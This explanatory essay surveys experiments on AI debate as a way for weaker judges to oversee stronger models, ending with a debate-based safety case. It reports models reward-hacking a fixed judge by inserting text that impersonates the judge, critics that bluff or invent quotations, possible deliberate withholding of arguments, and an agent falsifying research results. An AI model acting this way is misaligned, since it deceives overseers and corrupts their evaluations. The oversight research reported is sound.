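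In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit, claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns revealing pixels to a judge. The judge was a program that guessed the digit from those pixels alone. With six pixels, it was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent when the pixels were chosen at random. With four, the figures were 85.2 and 48.2 per cent. The debaters searched for good moves instead of learning them, so the experiment tested the debate game but not whether debaters can be trained to play it well.

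Later experiments replaced the image with a story. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a set-up in which the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge has not. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story and can support them with certified quotes from it. A judge who guesses is right half the time. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong.

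The first such experiments, with one or two turns of argument, did not help human judges. Results improved when debaters could quote at greater length and respond to each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported that debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 per cent for AI judges and from 60 to 88 per cent for human judges. Choosing more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

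That experiment selected the best arguments from several samples and did not update the models. An earlier attempt to train debaters had produced no significant gain. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, again on questions about stories. Hammond and Adam-Day add that the trained debaters quoted more, and that training a single consultant the same way did not make the judge more accurate.

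A certified quote, like a revealed pixel, cannot be false. The judge in these experiments resembles one who reads only the few bits of a long input that the debaters point out. This is a real use of debate, but some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than checking an argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can also read the story.

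### Debates the judge is not skilled enough to settle

A 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind included tasks in mathematics, programming and logic, where a weaker AI judge saw the same problem as the debaters. On these tasks, debate beat consultancy but improved little on the judge answering directly.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate does help. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of the model can agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

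The table uses macro-F1, which averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. A judge can have high accuracy without checking anything. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41. The table gives the change in macro-F1 with a critic, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution for itself.

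| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

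The last two changes could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt reduced the first to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the argument instead of verifying it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these differences matters more. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) add a mathematics task and conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability.

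Where debate helped, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before, so soundness improved with no loss of completeness. But the proposer was trying to solve the problem, so its errors were honest mistakes, which may be easier to catch than lies. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rebuttals changed few verdicts.

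People can lack skill too, and often start with a mistaken belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics, such as the safety of "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent (38 of 92 people) before the debate to 57.6 per cent (53 of 92) after it, whereas a single consultant left it about the same. About half the participants held a false general belief at the start, which helps to explain why they initially did worse than guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy after the debate runs from about 47 to 68 per cent, so it is not certain that the judges ended up better than guessing. Majority votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3 per cent.

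The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both models already answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly, so debate had more room to mislead them than to help. That does not explain why the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

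AI judges can be more accurate than people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debates about COVID-19 made human judges 6.9 per cent more accurate, while consultancy made them slightly less accurate. AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were 78.5 per cent accurate with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

Evidence conflicts on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed, although they often wrote better arguments for the opposite side. This favours honest debaters only where the models' beliefs are true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, panels of seven copies of one AI judge discussed their verdicts after the debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct view 16.5 per cent of the time and an incorrect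 one 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, they gave up a correct view 11.1 per cent of the time and an incorrect one 27.8 per cent of the time.

### Training debaters against a fixed judge

In most of these debate experiments, the debaters did not learn from the judge's verdicts. Training on the verdicts is a harder test because it rewards a debater for any mistake it can get the judge to make. Exploiting such mistakes is known as reward hacking.

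Kenton, Janzer and colleagues ran this test at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model learned both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the solver faced the same judge without a critic. Only the experimenters had the correct answers, which they used to measure accuracy.

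Without a critic, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

With a critic, these tricks did not take over, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher than without a critic, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that solver. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra two points, since without an answer key nobody would know when to stop training. The comparison rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with correct answers. The researchers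 also warn that their statistics overstate the certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The critic did not become honest, because it was rewarded for objecting. By late in training it rarely confirmed correct solutions, although its prompt told it to. It often pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early experiments with no limit on length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. A limit of 50 to 150 words solved this but left less space to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

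When the judge had no private reasoning and its answers were limited to fifty words, the critic invented quotations and the judge believed them. Letting the solver reply had made no difference with the stronger judge, but with this weaker one it brought accuracy almost back to the level of an ordinary debate with the stronger judge, even though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

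In a further test relevant to completeness, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with access to the correct answers, but this was not enough for it to convince the judge. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, yet it improved only slowly when its reward depended on bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too resistant to changing its verdict.

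It is not clear whether the critic has to learn at all. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by selection. For each of 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each, and a weaker model scored every pair. A "best of n" strategy draws n solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If r is a solution's rank from the bottom among N solutions, the chance of keeping it is

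(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With N = 50 and n = 10, the chance of selecting the top solution rises from 2 per cent to about 18 per cent. Reversing the ranking in the same formula selects the criticisms that hurt the solver most. This makes it possible to strengthen either player separately without any training.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting better criticisms made no measurable difference. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic was no better than none and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the solver. The results may differ because picking the best of ten solutions keeps the solver close to its original behaviour, whereas long training gives it time to find whatever a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment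 suggests that a stronger critic might matter only once the solver has begun to exploit the ordinary one, a point its experiment may not have reached.

### What has to hold besides the protocol

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on debate, setting out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. Debate is supposed to train the agent to be honest. The safety case rests on four claims, and the protocol's theorem supports only part of the second.

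The first claim is that the agent has become good at the debate game. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching debaters from different stages of training against each other. Both players improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. Levelling off does not prove that play is close to optimal, because a model that deliberately withheld its best arguments would level off too. The sketch therefore also requires some guarantee that training explores enough strategies. The first claim failed in Guan and Hou's attempt at prover-estimator debate, where the prover's behaviour barely changed during training.

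The second is that a good debater is mostly honest. This requires a protocol that rewards honesty, a judge whose mistakes the debaters cannot exploit, and some way to handle obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind experiment gives only partial support. The solver gave more correct answers, but the critic, played by the same network, learned to bluff. The judge also assessed only the final answer, so a solver could earn full reward for a correct answer with faulty reasoning.

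The third claim is that the agent will not become much less honest after deployment, when its tasks may differ from those in training. Buhl and colleagues propose to continue the debate training during deployment, so people have to keep supplying judgements. The experiments with trained debaters measured performance on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, so they did not test this claim.

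The last claim is that the deployment can tolerate some errors. Training can at best make lies rare, and an agent that is honest in 99 per cent of 10,000 tasks still lies in 100 of them. This may be acceptable when serious harm would take many successful lies and the company can catch and correct some of them first. It is not acceptable if a single false result could cause a disaster, because a model that lies rarely may do so when the stakes are highest.
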